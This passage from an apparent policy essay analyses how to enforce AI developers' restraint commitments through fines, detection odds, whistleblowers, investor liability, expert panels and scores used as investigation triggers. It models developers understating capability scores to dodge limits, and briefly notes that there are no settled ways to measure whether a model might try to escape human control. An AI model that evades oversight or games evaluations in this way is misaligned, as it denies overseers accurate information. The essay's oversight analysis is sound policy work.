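| 50% | $800 million | $400 million |
| 90% | $444 million | $44 million |

New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Even if detection were certain, that fine would offset only 0.25% of the gain in this example.

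California's SB 53 has the same maximum penalty per violation, but it requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. A restraint commitment in such a framework therefore has some legal force. A developer can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A regulator could recover lost revenue but couldn't undo research that a restricted model had already helped with. It could instead delay the developer's next model. If a developer skips a 14-day wait and has a 50% chance of getting away with it, an extra 28-day wait for its next model would cancel the expected gain, provided that each day is worth the same. The regulator wouldn't need to estimate the breach's dollar value.

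A 50% chance of detection is harder to achieve than it sounds, because evaluators have to notice the breach, be free to report it, and explain it clearly enough for someone to act. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the overall chance is 51%. If restrictions on publishing cut the chance that evaluators are free to report to 40%, the overall chance falls to 26%, and the penalty needed rises to about $1.6 billion.

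Restrictions on publishing are a concern. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But Reuters' sources said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks to rivals. METR could still publish its main conclusions despite Anthropic's later redactions, so the redactions probably hindered outsiders from checking METR's reasoning more than they reduced the chance of a serious breach becoming public.

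Compliant developers can also be punished by mistake. If the chance of this is q, compliance is worthwhile only when (p − q) × F ≥ G. With p at 50% and q at 10%, the required penalty in the example rises from $800 million to $1 billion. A noisy metric therefore requires larger penalties, which cost compliant developers more when they are wrongly punished.

Developers also respond to how likely they think they are to be caught. Volkswagen's diesel deception eventually cost it more than €30 billion, far more than it could have saved by cheating. The people responsible presumably thought that nobody would find out.

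### Reputation, staff and investors

Publicity could matter more than today's fines, because exposure can cost a company far more. In an invented example, exposure leads to a $1 million fine, $300 million in lost sales, $100 million in staff losses and $200 million in payments to investors. The total is $601 million, so a 67% chance of detection would deter a breach worth $400 million to the company.

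Amodei gives some evidence that reputation affects AI companies. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that candidates may cite the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. A company's reputation also improves as soon as it makes a public promise, but suffers from a breach only if someone finds out.

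Engineers know whether their team used a restricted model or ran an official test with poor tools, and one who resigns in protest can draw attention to such practices. Companies can discourage staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. After press coverage, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former staff from those agreements.

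Investor liability is newer. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed a registration statement to sell shares to the public. Under US law, buyers in such an offering can sue over a materially false statement in that document, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This gives executives a strong reason to check what they say about capabilities. It may help explain why Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, a day after publishing an assessment that its newest released model had not met it.

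But investors can recover money only if they lose money. A breach that helps the company overtake its rivals may raise the share price until someone exposes it. A company can also protect itself by warning in the prospectus that its commitments may change. Investor liability therefore discourages false statements about a commitment more than it discourages abandoning one.

Ordinary liability for harm has a different gap: a developer that understates its index score by two points to avoid a delay may injure nobody, or may contribute to a catastrophe larger than it could pay for. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside new regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that it is vital but insufficient alone.

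### Letting a panel judge the substance

Penalties don't help when a developer complies with the wording of a commitment but defeats its purpose. A commitment could instead forbid developers to advance the frontier "in substance" and let a panel of experts decide whether a model does so. The panel could look at untracked capabilities, internal models and how staff use them. If a new model scored slightly below the company's best but was much better at designing AI experiments, the panel could still decide that it advanced the frontier.

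British tax law has a similar arrangement. Since 2013, a general anti-abuse rule has covered schemes that follow the wording of tax law but that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. An independent advisory panel gives an opinion on each case referred to it, and a court must take it into account. The panel publishes its opinions without naming the taxpayers. Its first opinion, in 2017, was against a scheme that rewarded employees with gold to avoid tax.

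An AI panel would have a harder job, because tax officials can usually work out how much tax a scheme avoided, while experts disagree even about how to measure AI capability. The panel would also have to decide quickly. If it took three months to judge a model, it would be useless for a 14-day wait unless the developer had to keep waiting until it decided.

A vague standard also causes problems. Developers that want to obey it would not know in advance what the panel would accept, and might delay harmless models to be safe. A less careful developer might treat the uncertainty as permission. Advance rulings and published decisions would help with both problems, because each decision would make the next one more predictable. Over time, though, developers could learn to game the panel's precedents as they would a written rule.

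Experts on such a panel might also be too close to the companies. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked for AI companies, hope to, or depend on donations from the companies' employees. A panel could reduce the problem with disclosure, fixed terms and a ban on members taking jobs at the companies for some years, but each measure would leave fewer qualified people willing to serve.

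Leaving the judgement to the developer is worse. In 2024 nobody outside Anthropic could say what would have counted as "meaningfully" advancing the frontier, and in 2025 OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Employees making such a decision can be sincere and still find the convenient interpretation more convincing. An outside panel doesn't have the same stake in the answer, even if its members have friends at the company.

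Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. This is a strong argument against a panel that announces only its verdict. A panel that published its evidence and reasoning would let other researchers find its mistakes, but it would face the same disputes over trade secrets as METR did.

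### A score as a gate or a prompt for investigation

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in Issues in Science and Technology that oversight should work through learning and inquiry because AI models adapt to their evaluations, although they accept that benchmarks can be valuable. One way to apply this to restraint commitments is to change the role of scores.

Under a ceiling rule, a developer may carry on if its score is below the limit. A regulator could instead use scores to decide when to investigate. A high score, a sudden jump or a suspiciously low result would start an inquiry. Permission to carry on would depend on the wider evidence, and a score below the limit would not grant it.

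In the earlier example, a developer's model would honestly score 165 under a limit of 160, and restraint would cost the developer $150 million. Under a gate, publishing 159 saves the full amount. Inspectors might instead investigate every model that scores above 160 and 60% of those that score lower, chosen because of other warning signs or at random. If an investigation has an 80% chance of leading to restraint for this model, the expected cost is $120 million with an honest score and $72 million with a low one. Hiding the capability then saves $48 million instead of $150 million, and would save nothing if inspectors investigated every model.

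Investigating everything may be affordable. METR's assessment of Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks, so thirty assessments of that size a year would need about 18 full-time staff. METR says it raised around $71 million in funding commitments in six months. But the assessment mainly answered one question about one company, so a full inquiry into a model's dangerous capabilities would probably cost several times as much. Finding qualified people may also be harder than raising the money.

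Inquiries can also go wrong in ways that a number can't. Inspectors may avoid conflict, or investigate an unpopular company more harshly. A favourable report can reassure the public too much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

There is still a good case for publishing a number. If Anthropic had backed its private assurances about the frontier with even a crude published limit in 2022, critics could have quickly checked Claude 3's scores against it, even if they disagreed about which version of GPT-4 to use.

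A numerical limit also makes the other safeguards more useful. Employees who suspect a breach can report something specific, and investors can point to a statement that proved false. The researchers who caught Volkswagen could show that its cars broke the legal emissions limit because the limit was a number. Volkswagen could have defended almost any result if it had promised only to make its cars reasonably clean.

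The number can still do harm if a low score counts as proof of safety. A developer with a dangerous model at 159 would then be better off than under a vague promise, because it could point to an official limit and refuse to answer further questions. Using the score only to prompt investigation removes most of the developer's protection and still gives critics a public number to test.
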